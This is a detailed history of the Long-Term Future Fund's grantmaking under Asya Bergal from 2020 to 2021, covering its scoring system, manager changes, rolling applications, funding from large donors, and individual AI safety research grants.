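# The Long-Term Future Fund under Asya Bergal, 2020 to 2021

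## The fund in 2020 and the change of chair

The Long-Term Future Fund was a charitable fund that made mostly small grants to people and projects meant to improve the long-run future, many of them in AI safety. It started in 2017 and closed in August 2026. An organisation called EA Funds ran it and three other funds, and handled their donations and payments. EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. In total, the fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to the announcement of its successor, *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (EA Funds, 2026).

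Matt Wage chaired the fund through 2020. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity to which EA Funds legally belonged, had announced him as chair in the summer of 2019, when Matthew Fallshaw left the team (*Changes to EA Funds management teams*, 2019). Asya Bergal joined as a fund manager in June 2020, became chair in February 2021, and announced in August 2023 that she was stepping down. Fund managers worked part-time, as volunteers in 2020, investigating applications and voting on grants rather than managing investments.

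### Purpose, donors and scope

From 4 to 7 December 2020 the managers answered questions from the public on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the introduction to that session, the Long-Term Future Fund's *Ask Us Anything!* (2020), they said they aimed to reduce global catastrophic risks, especially those from advanced AI and pandemics, and to promote longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Almost any kind of project that served those aims could qualify. The main legal limit came from the Centre's charitable status, which ruled out political campaigns and made it difficult to invest in private companies. One manager who had taken part in two rounds could not remember losing a grant to these limits, partly because the managers could pass such applications to private donors.

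The money came from large and small donors who preferred to let someone else choose the grants. Donations could be irregular. In the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2019 grant recommendations, the managers describe an unexpected gift of about $715,000, which led them to reopen applications for two weeks. By early December 2020, the fund had received roughly $1.2 million in donations that year.

Individuals and very small projects had few other sources of funding. Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, said in the December session that his impression was that Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving, very rarely made grants below about $300,000. Many private donors disliked giving to individuals and new organisations, which often lack charity status, so gifts to them earn no tax deduction. The Centre for Effective Altruism had set up a way for donors to give to it as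 a charity and take the deduction, after which it paid the individual. The fund also focused on individuals partly because other funders already covered established organisations. Habryka thought that much more of the fund's money would have gone to such organisations without Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to large donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn.

The fund had five managers (Wage, Helen Toner, Habryka, Adam Gleave and Bergal), who generally spent three to ten hours a week on the work. They ran three grant rounds a year and judged all the applications in each round together after its deadline. In 2020 the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million, so roughly one application in six succeeded and the average grant was about $38,000.

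### From application form to payment

An application began with a short form. One manager estimated that 30 to 60 minutes would be enough for a project the applicant had already thought through, then revised this to one to four hours. The manager thought more polish than that would not help.

After the deadline, the managers first rejected applications that were out of scope or clearly too weak. These desk rejections made up about 40% of applications. The managers estimated that they funded between 15 and 30% of the applications that were not obvious rejections. The 2020 figures are consistent with this estimate. If 40% of that year's 211 applications were desk-rejected, about 127 remained, and the 34 grants were 27% of those.

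The chair assigned each surviving application to a manager, who investigated it. In autumn 2020, for example, Lee Sharkey applied for funding to spend the year before his PhD studying ways to monitor the internal processes of AI agents as they run, to catch undesirable behaviour early. Bergal wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's November 2020 grant recommendations that she had read some preliminary work he shared, considered his master's research on models of the brain, and sent his proposal to several AI safety researchers. She was not sure that the method from his master's work would scale to real-time monitoring, but thought he would make progress. The fund granted him $44,668.

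The managers then voted. Adam Gleave explained in the December session that they scored each application from −5 to +5, where 0 meant no impact, and that the funding bar was 2.5. Because the decision depended on the average score rather than a majority, two enthusiastic managers could get a grant approved when their colleagues were indifferent, but not easily when one of them expected harm. For example, if five managers gave a project 5, 4, 2, 1 and 1, the average would be 2.6 and the project would be funded, although three of the five had scored it below the bar. If one manager expected harm and changed a 1 to −2, the average would drop to 2.0 and the project would be rejected.

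The managers discussed applications alongside the scoring and had to declare any conflict of interest. The policy, inherited from the Centre, covered any organisation that a manager worked or volunteered for, had worked for in the past twelve months, or expected to join. A manager with such a tie took no part in the decision. Jonas Vollmer, who ran EA Funds and advised the managers, said in the session that the policy did not ban all grants involving a conflict of interest. The field was so small that a ban would have excluded many applicants. Vollmer also conceded that the managers might have handled one conflict in 2019 badly.

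A successful vote produced a recommendation, and the Centre for Effective Altruism then carried out due diligence before any money was paid out, checking among other things that the grant fell within its charitable purposes. Grantees later had to report how they had spent the money. The fund mostly evaluated results in detail only when someone asked for a renewal because, as Gleave pointed out, many grants were too small to be worth studying closely. The managers did not make formal forecasts of what a grant would achieve. They could in principle have used their scores to check later whether divisive grants did better or worse than the ones everybody liked, but in 2020 this was still an idea.

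Finally, the fund published a payout report, which listed the grants with the managers' reasons. Grantees saw their entries before publication. Some people had told the managers that the reports put them off applying, and in November 2020 the fund made its first anonymous grant, of up to $40,000, to a PhD student in AI safety whose university salary was too low to cover a new laptop. Since donors could not judge the choice, the managers asked Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher with no connection to the fund, to review it. He thought the grant was clearly above the bar for funding.

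### The November 2020 round

That round supported ten projects with up to $355,000. Outside the normal cycle, the fund also granted Richard Ngo up to $150,000 for a PhD at Cambridge on the analogy between the development of human intelligence and that of artificial general intelligence. Applications had tripled since the previous round, and the number that scored well had doubled. The managers' best guess was that outreach had caused both increases, particularly through the job board and newsletter of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation.

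Nine of the ten grants went to individuals. The smallest was $3,579, for Maximilian Negele to study how long institutions such as universities and Catholic orders have lasted, which bears on whether a foundation could keep its money safe for centuries. The largest was $100,000, for Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical work on AI alignment. Habryka said this grant excited him more than any other in the round, but that he had not fully understood her research agenda and had relied on references from other researchers. He probably could not have avoided this with five part-time managers and such a technical field, but it meant that an applicant's standing among people the managers trusted could matter a great deal.

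### What the managers wanted to fund, and what stood in the way

The December session opened the day after that report appeared. Gleave wanted more applications in biosecurity, which he found about as promising as AI at the margin and much more neglected by longtermists. He also wanted to buy time for people already doing good work in badly paid jobs. He argued that if he would happily pay someone $Y a year to do the work alone, and their employer paid them $X, the fund should be willing to pay the difference, Y − X, provided the person had a good plan for the money. Another manager's list of topics included information security and the balance between attack and defence in a world of advanced AI, as well as the likelihood and moral value of extraterrestrial life.

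Bergal was not excited about general scientific progress unless it did something particular for existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss). Nor was she excited about climate change, which already had plenty of attention and which she thought unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. When she turned down a serious application, it was usually because she thought the project would not matter enough for the long-term future even if it went well. The second most common reason was doubt that the applicant could carry it out. The managers had declined even professors, one of them with tens of thousands of citations, whose projects were only loosely connected to the fund's aims.

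Money was not the tightest constraint on the kind of grant the fund already made. The fund had about $315,000, and one manager's median guess was that the team could spend $2 million over the next year without lowering its standards. Vollmer thought $15 million a year by 2025 was a plausible goal, and that the main obstacle was the capacity to evaluate grants. The managers wanted to propose projects themselves and look for people to do them, which they called active grantmaking, but none of them had the time. Adding managers would help only up to a point, because each one would make the committee harder to coordinate.

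Funding three larger organisations at $500,000 a year each would have taken nearly the whole budget, and Habryka doubted that the team could check their work well enough to justify grants of that size. The supply of good applications also limited the fund. Gleave reported that the November round had brought more applications scoring at least 2.0 than any before it, but that they made up a smaller share of the total. Indiscriminate advertising could therefore easily have added more reading time than the extra good applications were worth.

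The managers disagreed publicly about risk. One participant suggested that the 2020 grants looked suspiciously easy to defend. Many of the April 2019 grants had seemed odd to this person when they were made, but quite a few now looked good, so the participant wondered whether the managers had begun to favour grants that donors would find reasonable at first glance. Habryka agreed that there had been pressure towards safer grants and believed the fund had lost a lot of expected value as a result. Gleave saw the fund as close to risk-neutral. About twice as many people complained to the managers that they took too much risk as complained that they took too little, and he thought it was worth making grants somewhat legible to donors because this kept the managers accountable. He knew of no rejected project that had turned out really well, but he had not looked systematically and would have heard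 only about projects that somebody else funded, so this is rather weak evidence that the managers took enough risk.

Gleave considered unclear messaging the fund's biggest mistake. In a recent survey, some donors were disappointed that there were no grants on climate change, and others were surprised by how many concerned AI. A participant reviewing the fund's past grants counted about 19 times as much money going to AI as to pandemics, although the fund's web page named the two side by side. Vollmer replied that few people applied for money for pandemic projects, and that giving the subject less prominence on the page might reduce applications further.

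### A new team

The search for managers began the same month. Until then, EA Funds had appointed them ad hoc and without fixed terms. Several managers across its funds expected to leave soon, and the funds were receiving a record number of applications. Jonas Vollmer and Sam Deere described the process in *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers* (2021). It ran until February 2021 and covered three of the four funds. The search was private, with existing managers, trustees and advisers nominating candidates, who could nominate others. Sixty-six new people applied, and sitting managers could reapply.

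Candidates evaluated a sample grant and wrote up ideas for active grantmaking, or sent in relevant earlier work. Those who wanted to be chair also set out a strategy for the fund. In most cases at least two reviewers graded the work without knowing whose it was. Interviews and reference checks followed, and a committee of Vollmer, Claire Zabel, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Nick Beckstead made the decisions.

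Vollmer and Deere defended keeping the search private partly because candidates recommended by the organisers' own contacts did substantially better on the anonymous tests than those suggested by other candidates or community members. This is some support for the method, but it cannot show how strangers would have done, because they had no way to apply. The organisers worried that relying on informal references could produce an echo chamber, and said they were unsure whether they had struck the right balance.

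The committee chose Bergal to chair the Long-Term Future Fund and Habryka and Gleave to serve with her, all for two-year terms. Wage stayed on as an adviser. Bergal was then a researcher at AI Impacts and had worked as a trader and software engineer. Gleave was doing a PhD in AI at Berkeley, and Habryka ran the online forum LessWrong. Bergal had also just accepted a job at Open Philanthropy. Vollmer and Deere wrote that they had considered the implications and expected the benefits to outweigh the downsides, but they did not specify either. EA Funds later announced in *EA Funds organisational update* (2023) that Bergal and the chair of its infrastructure fund, who had also joined Open Philanthropy, would step down as part of an effort to separate the two organisations.

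EA Funds had set out to increase its capacity, but the appointments left this fund with a regular team of three people, down from five. Vollmer and Deere planned to appoint more managers over the following months, and brought in three guest managers for the March and April 2021 round. By then, applications to EA Funds had exceeded the record set in November.

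## How the fund grew and changed its rules in 2021

Applications for the spring round closed on 7 March 2021. The fund received 129, desk-rejected 33 and evaluated the other 96. At the end of the month, Bergal told donors in *The Long-Term Future Fund has room for more funding, right now* (2021) that the round would cost $1.5 million to $2 million. That was three to four times as much as any of the previous five rounds, and most of what the fund had in the bank.

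Bergal compared the round with April 2019, when the fund had received 91 applications and made 13 grants. Applications had risen by 42%. The average request had grown from about $50,000 to about $80,000, and the median had doubled to about $50,000. Some applicants wanted to run larger projects or receive longer funding, but individuals were also asking for much higher annual salaries. She thought the managers would probably adopt a more standard salary policy by the next round.

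The fund made 25 grants from the round and two outside it. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) puts the total at $1,650,795, of which the managers expected to get back up to $220,000. The total was more than the fund had spent in all of 2020. Two more payout reports covered the rest of the year.

| Payout report | Grants | Total | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 27 | $1,650,795 | about $61,000 |
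| July 2021 | 18 | $982,469 | about $55,000 |
| December 2021 | 34 | $2,081,577 | about $61,000 |
| All three | 79 | $4,714,841 | about $60,000 |

The last total is slightly uncertain. The heading on the fund's web page for *December 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, gives $2,123,577, which is $42,000 more than the figure in the text, and the page doesn't explain the difference. The fund made more than twice as many grants in 2021 as in 2020 and, by either figure, spent about three and a half times as much.

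### Guest managers and the funding bar

Daniel Eth, Evan Hubinger and Ozzie Gooen were the three guest managers in the spring round. They worked temporarily and under close supervision. Hubinger then joined the regular team, and Luisa Rodriguez was a guest manager in June and July.

The fund was still using guest managers in 2023, but supervising new people took up a lot of the chair's time. That year, Bergal wrote that the time she spent on an application was roughly inversely proportional to how long its main evaluator had been at the fund. She had also become less keen on solving the shortage by hiring people she thought less strong, because checking their work made her even more of a bottleneck.

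In her March announcement, Bergal said these changes might have led the managers to lower their standards unintentionally, though she did not think they had. When a reader asked why this was possible, she replied that Wage and Toner had left, three guests had arrived, and the managers had moved their discussions from one spreadsheet into a separate document for each application. As a result, one manager felt less able to keep track of the round. But Bergal had followed all the grants closely and had sometimes asked the old managers for advice. She believed that the old managers would have made similar decisions, and that spending had risen mostly because there were more applications, not because the average application was much better. Her answer is plausible, but she was judging her own standards. Asking Wage and Toner to score a sample of the applications without knowing the outcomes would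 have been a better test.

Another participant, writing as xccf, suspected that the bar was too high. If the managers refuse someone who asks for $40 an hour, xccf argued, they have judged that an hour of this person's work is worth less than $40, so the applicant would do more good by earning $40 elsewhere and donating it. If the managers would be sorry to see the rejected 80% do this, they should fund more of them. Bergal replied that she was rejecting a proposal rather than a person, and that many of these people could apply with a better one. Helping them find it would take mentoring, which the managers had no time for.

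xccf asked why the fund didn't support anyone with enough talent and worry less about the project. Bergal gave talent a lot of weight, but she thought poor work could put capable people off a young field. Her example was cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival, which has never won scientific respect. xccf thought poor work would be forgotten, and that a small team judging proposals in a hurry would miss unconventional ideas, since even academic reviewers had rejected papers that later won Nobel Prizes. Bergal answered that the fund had deliberately chosen managers with different views, and that many grants had fallen below the bar for at least one of them. Neither had much evidence on the main question, whether poor work harms a field or is forgotten.

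Excluding desk rejections (applications rejected at first reading), the fund's acceptance rate rose from 26% in spring (25 of 96 applications) to a reported 54% in the second half of 2021. The managers may have lowered their standards, or they may have desk-rejected more applications and so evaluated a stronger group. The success rate among all applications would have stayed at its spring level of 19% if they had desk-rejected about 64% of them, compared with 26% in spring. They did not publish the actual share for the second half of the year.

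The applicants may have changed too. Linchuan Zhang, who became a manager in January 2022, thought that an acceptance rate of about 50% was normal for the fund's applicants, and that acceptance rates depended more on who applied than on how a funder worked. At the EA Infrastructure Fund, another of the four funds, Max Daniel and his colleagues accepted 71% of the applications they evaluated between May and August 2021. They found this high at first, but after a quick review they tentatively concluded that their decisions had been broadly correct.

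Later figures suggest that stricter first readings were not the whole explanation. From March 2022 to March 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million. It funded 30% of applications, compared with 16% in 2020. Either the applications had improved or the fund had lowered its bar, and it is impossible to tell which from acceptance rates alone. A somewhat lower bar might also have been right for a fund with much more money.

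### Applications at any time

Under the fund's old calendar, the next deadline after 7 March was 13 June, with decisions by 9 July, according to *Apply to EA Funds now*. Someone who just missed the March deadline could wait about four months for an answer unless the managers treated the application as urgent. By July the fund had switched to rolling applications. In *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime (LTFF and EAIF only)*, EA Funds said it aimed to evaluate most applications within 21 days and all of them within 42. Applicants could ask for anywhere from $1,000 to $500,000, and sometimes more.

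Bergal believed the idea had come from Gooen, and in 2023 she called it the biggest change she had pushed for as chair. Other funders either had deadlines or supported a narrower range of work, so a fund that considered almost anything at any time would hear about projects that nobody else could fund. She guessed that this had increased the fund's impact considerably. Her guess is hard to check without knowing which grantees could have found money elsewhere.

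The change was hard on the managers. Under the old system, people with other jobs could plan around a few busy weeks. Now every application had its own deadline, and the work was continuous. The number of applications a year had quadrupled since 2020, but the managers were working no more hours than before, perhaps fewer. They also had no formal boss, so Bergal could not count on anyone, herself included, to work regular hours.

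By 2023 a single manager evaluated most applications before Bergal reviewed them. She wrote that the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". This was a loss because the system of average scores had depended on several managers reading the same proposal and noticing different problems.

Response times worsened. The median from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days, so the fund missed its aim of answering most people within 21. The mean across all time was 54 days, though Bergal warned that this figure was very unstable. The delays were partly due to the collapse in November 2022 of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose charitable foundation had been another large funder. The fund then received more applications, and each decision mattered more because less money was available elsewhere.

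Bergal accepted a fair share of the blame and changed the application form to advise people with urgent requests to also apply to other funders. She listed possible remedies, including a full-time chair and a return to fixed rounds, but did not expect to push for a major restructuring before she left.

A former manager replied that the shortage of time had also made the fund insular, because managers relied on their own networks and other people's impressions and so were much more likely to fund applicants they already knew of. If so, rolling applications helped strangers less than Bergal had hoped, because strangers take longer to assess.

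### Optional public reports

In November 2021 Bergal and Vollmer announced that applicants could ask to stay out of the payout report (*Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees*, 2021). Asking would very rarely affect the decision for an individual or a new organisation, but it might slightly reduce an established organisation's chance of a grant. If the managers were uncomfortable making a grant privately with EA Funds money, they might ask to pass the application to private donors or other large funders.

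Bergal sympathised with people who did not apply because of the reports. They might worry about their job prospects, for example, or want money for mental health support without everyone knowing. She wanted the fund to become a good default source of money for individuals and new organisations, and thought the benefit of funding more people outweighed the loss of transparency.

One donor, Devon Fritz, doubted that paying for mental health support was among the best ways to improve the long-term future. If the fund kept all such grants private, he said, he could not take them into account when deciding whether to donate. He suggested publishing totals by type of grant without naming anyone. Bergal liked the idea but wanted grantees to be able to opt out of being counted even in broad categories. In April 2022, another donor worried that donations might disappear into "mysterious black holes".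 Caleb Parikh, who had just taken over EA Funds, answered that the organisation referred private grants to private funders, and that EA Funds was mostly for donors who were happy to rely on the managers' judgement.

The practice seems to have been different in late 2021. The fund referred two grants, worth $110,000, to private funders, and the December report listed both with the grantees' names. The fund left two other grants out of the report at the grantees' request. Bergal later calculated that 11% of the funding recommended between January 2022 and April 2023 went to grants without a public report. She did not say how much of this came from the fund's own donors.

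The reports were also getting later and shorter. In December 2021, a donor commenting on *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime!* noticed that the fund had published no grants since April and showed a balance of about $2.5 million, and wondered whether it was still making grants. Vollmer replied that the two funds with rolling applications had made dozens of grants since their last reports.

The December 2021 report came out more than eight months after the grants it described, and the managers gave no reasons for some of the smaller grants. Parikh said in August 2022 that writing reports took time away from evaluating applications, and that the fund had less duty to be transparent because so much of its money came from Open Philanthropy. But a reader said that dozens of people had told him they were wary of applying because they knew too little about what the fund wanted. Nobody had counted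 how many applicants were put off by public reports or how many needed them.

In October 2022 EA Funds launched a public database, which listed each public grant with its amount and a short description but not the managers' reasons. Bergal had stopped requiring full reports after the 2021 report. She hoped that managers would write up grants on their own initiative, and later admitted that this was obviously never going to happen without her encouragement. She still thought the tradeoff was good, because she had always cared more about making good grants than about adding to public knowledge of how to make them.

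### Institutional money and Open Philanthropy

Small donors could not pay for this growth. In April 2021 a forum participant asked why Open Philanthropy did not just give the fund $1 million a year. Bergal said that she would probably approach large funders if the gap persisted, and that the fund had just applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported in *July 2021* that Jaan Tallinn gave $675,000 through that body. At the end of the year he gave another $1,417,000 the same way, and Open Philanthropy gave $2,583,000. These two later grants total exactly $4 million, which suggests that Open Philanthropy topped up Tallinn's gift to a round figure. Bergal expected the fund to rely mainly on larger funders from then on.

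Both sources had close ties to the fund's managers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists Habryka as one of six people who advised the donors in the round that produced the $1,417,000. Each adviser estimated how much good more money would do at each applicant, and each donor decided how far to trust each adviser. The Long-Term Future Fund received the round's largest grant. The announcement does not mention whether Habryka scored his own fund.

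Bergal started working at Open Philanthropy in April 2021. She worked for the fund as a volunteer, under an agreement with her employer about how much time she could spend on it. From the July report onwards, she stated that her views were not Open Philanthropy's, and that applicants could not judge their chances there from whether the fund had given them a grant or rejected them.

By 2023 Open Philanthropy was paying a substantial part of the fund's budget and all of EA Funds' operating costs. Claire Zabel, who supervised Bergal at Open Philanthropy, also sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds and regularly advised Parikh. None of this shows that Open Philanthropy decided individual grants, but an applicant it had turned down could reasonably wonder how independent the fund's judgment would be.

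When the two organisations announced their separation that year, they hoped small projects would depend less on a single funder and people would feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy. Bergal's departure was part of the separation, and Parikh would meet a different board member. Open Philanthropy also replaced its fixed grant with a temporary offer to add $2 for every $1 others donated, up to $3.5 million for each fund over six months.

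Independence left the Long-Term Future Fund with an expected shortfall. Parikh estimated that the fund could spend $1 million a month on good projects. He expected about $120,000 a month in donations, which the matching would raise to $360,000, leaving $640,000 a month of those projects unfunded. Donors used up the whole match by late December 2023.

### The fund in 2026

The fund closed in August 2026, and EA Funds has taken no applications or donations for it since. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), Parikh explained that many other funders now did similar work, that the managers had other valuable things to do, and that the unusual grants he liked best created legal and reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism. The managers planned to spend about $2.8 million of the remaining money on existing applicants and other longtermist projects,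 mostly through Habryka's new grantmaking platform, Lightcone Commons. About another $0.9 million was to go to the fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

The successor has a full-time head and takes applications at any time. EA Funds plans to publish quarterly reports on it, which will count private grants in the totals without naming the recipients, much as Fritz suggested in 2021.

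## Grants to independent researchers and students

Most of the fund's 79 grants in 2021 went to individuals. The managers paid some of them to do independent research, some to work on a doctorate, and some to learn enough machine learning to start research. They also funded a few places where newcomers could train. Many recipients had little or no record in AI safety, so the managers often relied more on their assessment of the applicant than on the proposed work.

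### Independent research

In spring 2021 John Wentworth, a former data scientist who published most of his research on LessWrong, received $35,000 to test the natural abstraction hypothesis. The hypothesis is that very different minds end up with roughly the same concepts because the world's structure makes certain summaries useful. A person can predict a lot about a tree from a summary that leaves out where its atoms are, and an AI system trained on the same world might find that summary useful too. If so, a trained model might already contain concepts close to the ones people care about, which would make the model easier to align. Four of the six managers gave the application the maximum score, one scored it lower, and one did not score it.

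Evan Hubinger, who evaluated the application, wrote in EA Funds' May report that he found the project very exciting. But he would have supported Wentworth even if the project had not excited him, because he wanted researchers who had already done good work to have "a sort of tenure". A researcher who has to persuade a funder of every project will tend to choose projects the funder already understands, and the managers could easily have been wrong about which ideas were promising. Hubinger also relied on the opinions of two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, who thought highly of Wentworth's work.

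Later in 2021 the managers recommended another grant to Wentworth, $50,000 for six months of general research. They passed it to a private funder because they thought such open-ended work might fall outside what a charity could pay for. Bergal and her colleagues wrote in the December report that they intended to make similar grants through EA Funds in future. The fund also paid $45,000 for someone to spend nine months as Wentworth's apprentice. Habryka knew little about the apprentice and was mostly betting on Wentworth.

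Hubinger applied the same reasoning to a doctoral researcher at Oxford who had designed a deliberately cautious AI agent. The fund gave a student $3,273 to help build a working demonstration of it. Hubinger suspected that the agent's theoretical guarantees would fail in modern machine learning, but he trusted the Oxford researcher's record. The student soon left the project, and by July the fund was paying someone else $28,320 to take it over. Hubinger again deferred to the researcher's choice of collaborator. Relying on a researcher's record saves the managers time, but they then check the people and projects around that researcher less closely.

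Adam Shimi had a PhD in distributed computing and asked for $60,000 to spend a year on AI alignment. Gleave liked his literature review on goal-directedness, the question of what it means for a system to pursue goals. But Gleave held long independent projects to a fairly high standard because he thought it was hard to be productive in isolation. Shimi met that standard partly because he had research experience and partly because Hubinger was mentoring him for about an hour a week. Shimi was also looking for a job at an organisation, which the pandemic had made harder. Gleave's main worry was that Shimi's earlier papers had only six citations, though Gleave did not know the field well enough to judge the papers himself.

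Hubinger did not vote on that grant. Later in the year he evaluated a further grant of $17,355 to Shimi, who was short of money, and called it "a very robustly good grant". Bergal and her colleagues did not explain why he could evaluate this application but not the earlier one.

Tegan McCaslin received $80,401, her third grant from the fund. She had compared the brains of primates and birds, and drafted a report on whether the same mental tasks are difficult for both evolution and deep learning. Daniel Eth, a guest manager, thought these questions were valuable and that many academics would dismiss them as too speculative. He considered it a weakness that both projects rested on very few data points.

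Eth also used the grant to describe the risks of working alone for years. The research can drift away from anything the field needs, and the researcher gets little feedback on either particular projects or their skills. Even good work may go unread because no organisation circulates it, which he thought had already happened to McCaslin. He suggested that she publish more unfinished work on the Effective Altruism Forum to get more feedback and readers.

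Joe Collman, who had received grants in 2019 and 2020, got another $35,000. He studied ways of using AI systems to help people supervise more capable ones. One such method is debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges between them. Collman had found a new problem with debate and proposed a change to the method, but had not written up the change in detail, so Gleave could not fully assess it. Gleave wrote in Bergal and colleagues' July report that he would usually want to see a clear record of successful projects after several years of funding. He gave Collman the benefit of the doubt because the research was a long shot, but said he would put more weight on concrete output next time.

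Hubinger's idea of tenure and Gleave's warning are hard to combine, because ambitious research often produces nothing visible for a long time, and a failed project looks much the same from outside. The managers had no rule for telling the two apart. By the end of 2021, they had renewed the grants of all four researchers at least once.

### Doctoral study

Alexander Turner received $30,000 for the third time. During his PhD he was working on how to build an AI system that does its task without causing serious side effects. Habryka had doubted this approach from the start and would not have recommended the first grant, in 2019, without the support of researchers he trusted. He was impressed, though, that Turner had taught himself the mathematics in public, asked for criticism early and explained his ideas clearly. By 2020 Habryka was more open to the approach. He also thought that a promising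 idea many people doubt can be a better use of money than an accepted one, because other people are less likely to pursue it. In 2021 he did little further investigation of the application.

The largest grant of the spring round was $250,000 for a computer science PhD focused on AI safety. Gleave was usually hesitant about such grants because of adverse selection. Governments, universities and supervisors all pay for PhDs, so the best students rarely need money from a small charitable fund, and those who apply to one are disproportionately people other funders have turned down.

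Suppose 100 strong and 100 weak students are looking for funding, and other funders support 80 of the strong ones and 20 of the weak ones. The fund then receives applications from the remaining 20 strong students and 80 weak ones. The share of strong students has fallen from a half to a fifth, so the fund has to be much better than the earlier funders at telling strong students from weak ones.

This student was a partial exception. After Brexit there was little PhD funding in Britain for people from abroad, and the student was not eligible for most of it. The remaining sources had earlier deadlines, and waiting for them would have delayed the PhD by a year. The lack of other funding was therefore weak evidence against the student. Offers from five universities showed academic ability, but not a commitment to AI safety. Gleave worried mainly that the student might settle on a topic with no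 bearing on the long-term future, which would matter because people tend to get hired for the kind of work they have already done.

Among the other doctoral grants, $90,000 went to a final-year student who had changed to a supervisor who suited the topic but had no money to fund it. Another $100,000 replaced part of the income of someone who cut back to half-time work at a large US research laboratory to do a PhD. Hubinger called this grant "quite marginal". The university was not well known, but the applicant would need a doctorate to lead an AI safety project at the laboratory.

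The fund also added to the stipends of students who already had a place. Gleave renewed one such grant, of $41,869 over two years, to help a PhD student living on about $21,000 a year pay for things like office equipment and a cleaner. He estimated that $20,000 a year would buy two to eight extra hours of productive work a week. Over a 50-week working year, that is 100 to 400 hours, at a cost of $50 to $200 an hour.

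Gleave then compared this with what he would pay for an hour of the median junior AI safety researcher's time. He would be very happy to pay $50, would slightly favour paying $100, and would lean against paying $200. So for a median researcher, the grant is worth making if it adds at least four hours a week, and doubtful if it adds only two.

However, he said he could easily go four times higher or lower depending on the person. For someone four times as valuable, $200 an hour is an excellent price, and the grant is worth making even at two hours a week. He would slightly favour paying at most $25 an hour for someone a quarter as valuable, so that grant isn't worth making even at eight hours. The calculation is still useful because it shows that the result depends mostly on how good the managers think the student is, since their estimate of the person's value varies by a factor of sixteen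 and the estimate of extra hours by a factor of four.

Gleave would pay slightly more for people already in the field. He preferred ten researchers who each produce 1.1 units of research to eleven who each produce one, although the total is the same, because people in a larger field spend more time communicating and the field's reputation depends partly on the average researcher. But a student who already has a place will probably carry on without a grant. Paying for someone to start a PhD could change a career, but Gleave thought that the fund's PhD grants had mostly brought forward something that would have happened later.

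He also acknowledged that none of the student's published work was aimed at the long-term future. He estimated a chance of about 25% that the student would fail to move to more relevant work within three years, and said he would regret the grant if that happened.

### Upskilling and places to train

A software engineer received $27,645 for a master's degree in machine learning at Cambridge. Hubinger generally favoured applicants who shared the fund's aims and wanted to gain skills or a qualification. The applicant did not yet know much about AI safety, but Hubinger thought the field badly needed more researchers and saw no strong warning signs. This is a much lower bar than Gleave set for independent research. It is reasonable for a smaller grant meant to test whether someone can do the work, but it depends on the managers being able to tell whether an applicant's interest is sincere. Bergal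 worried that paying for undergraduate degrees was unusually likely to attract people who only pretended to care about the fund's causes.

AI Safety Camp, where participants try out research in teams, received $85,000. The fund had supported it several times and was its most reliable funder. Habryka had worried since 2019 that participants got too little mentoring, so he surveyed some past participants and spoke to alumni who had since done promising work. The mentoring did not seem to have improved much, but some of the people he asked reported very large benefits and none had noticed substantial harm. At worst, they thought the camp had been slightly less useful than what they would have done otherwise.

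Most renewals got less checking than this, but Habryka did not say how many people replied, and he had sought out some alumni because they had done well. People who had a bad time or left the field were probably harder to reach. The survey is fair evidence that the camp helped some people a lot, but weaker evidence that it rarely did harm.

David Krueger had just joined the faculty at Cambridge and received up to $200,000 for PhD students and computing. Gleave thought that only one university group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, had enough people working on technical AI safety to sustain itself. A student in a group like this might save six months to a year of reading and catching up after graduation. Krueger could also recruit students with no connection to effective altruism, which Gleave saw as perhaps the largest benefit and one of the least certain. Krueger also needed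 more computing power, since his new laboratory had only about two graphics processors per student.

The money was unrestricted, so Krueger might spend it on a student the managers would have rejected. Gleave accepted this risk because Krueger had a strong incentive to choose well and needed to make offers quickly. The managers also agreed with the Survival and Flourishing Fund that the first $120,000 it awarded to Krueger would go back to the Long-Term Future Fund, which could reduce the grant's cost to $80,000. Gleave thought the grant's short-term effects alone were barely enough to justify it.

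The largest grant the fund published that year was $305,000 for the PIBBSS fellowship, a summer programme of 10 to 12 weeks. It matched people from fields outside AI with AI safety researchers, for example to study what can be learned about alignment from evolution. Hubinger was impressed by the mentors who had signed up but was not sure that the fellows would stay in AI safety afterwards. He thought the grant was worth making, partly to find out whether they would.

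### What became of the grants

The best attempt to check the fund's record covers an earlier period. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Nuño Sempere (2021) looked at the 28 grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. Ozzie Gooen, later a guest manager, had suggested the project. Sempere left out five grants because of conflicts of interest, searched for the others on Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and judged how each had turned out.

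| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere put the grants' success rate at 30 to 40%, but by his own count 11 of the 23, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. The rate would still be 48% if all six grants with unknown outcomes failed, and 74% if they all succeeded. Those six matter more when measured by funding, because they received over a third of the money. When Sempere followed up on some of them, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find.

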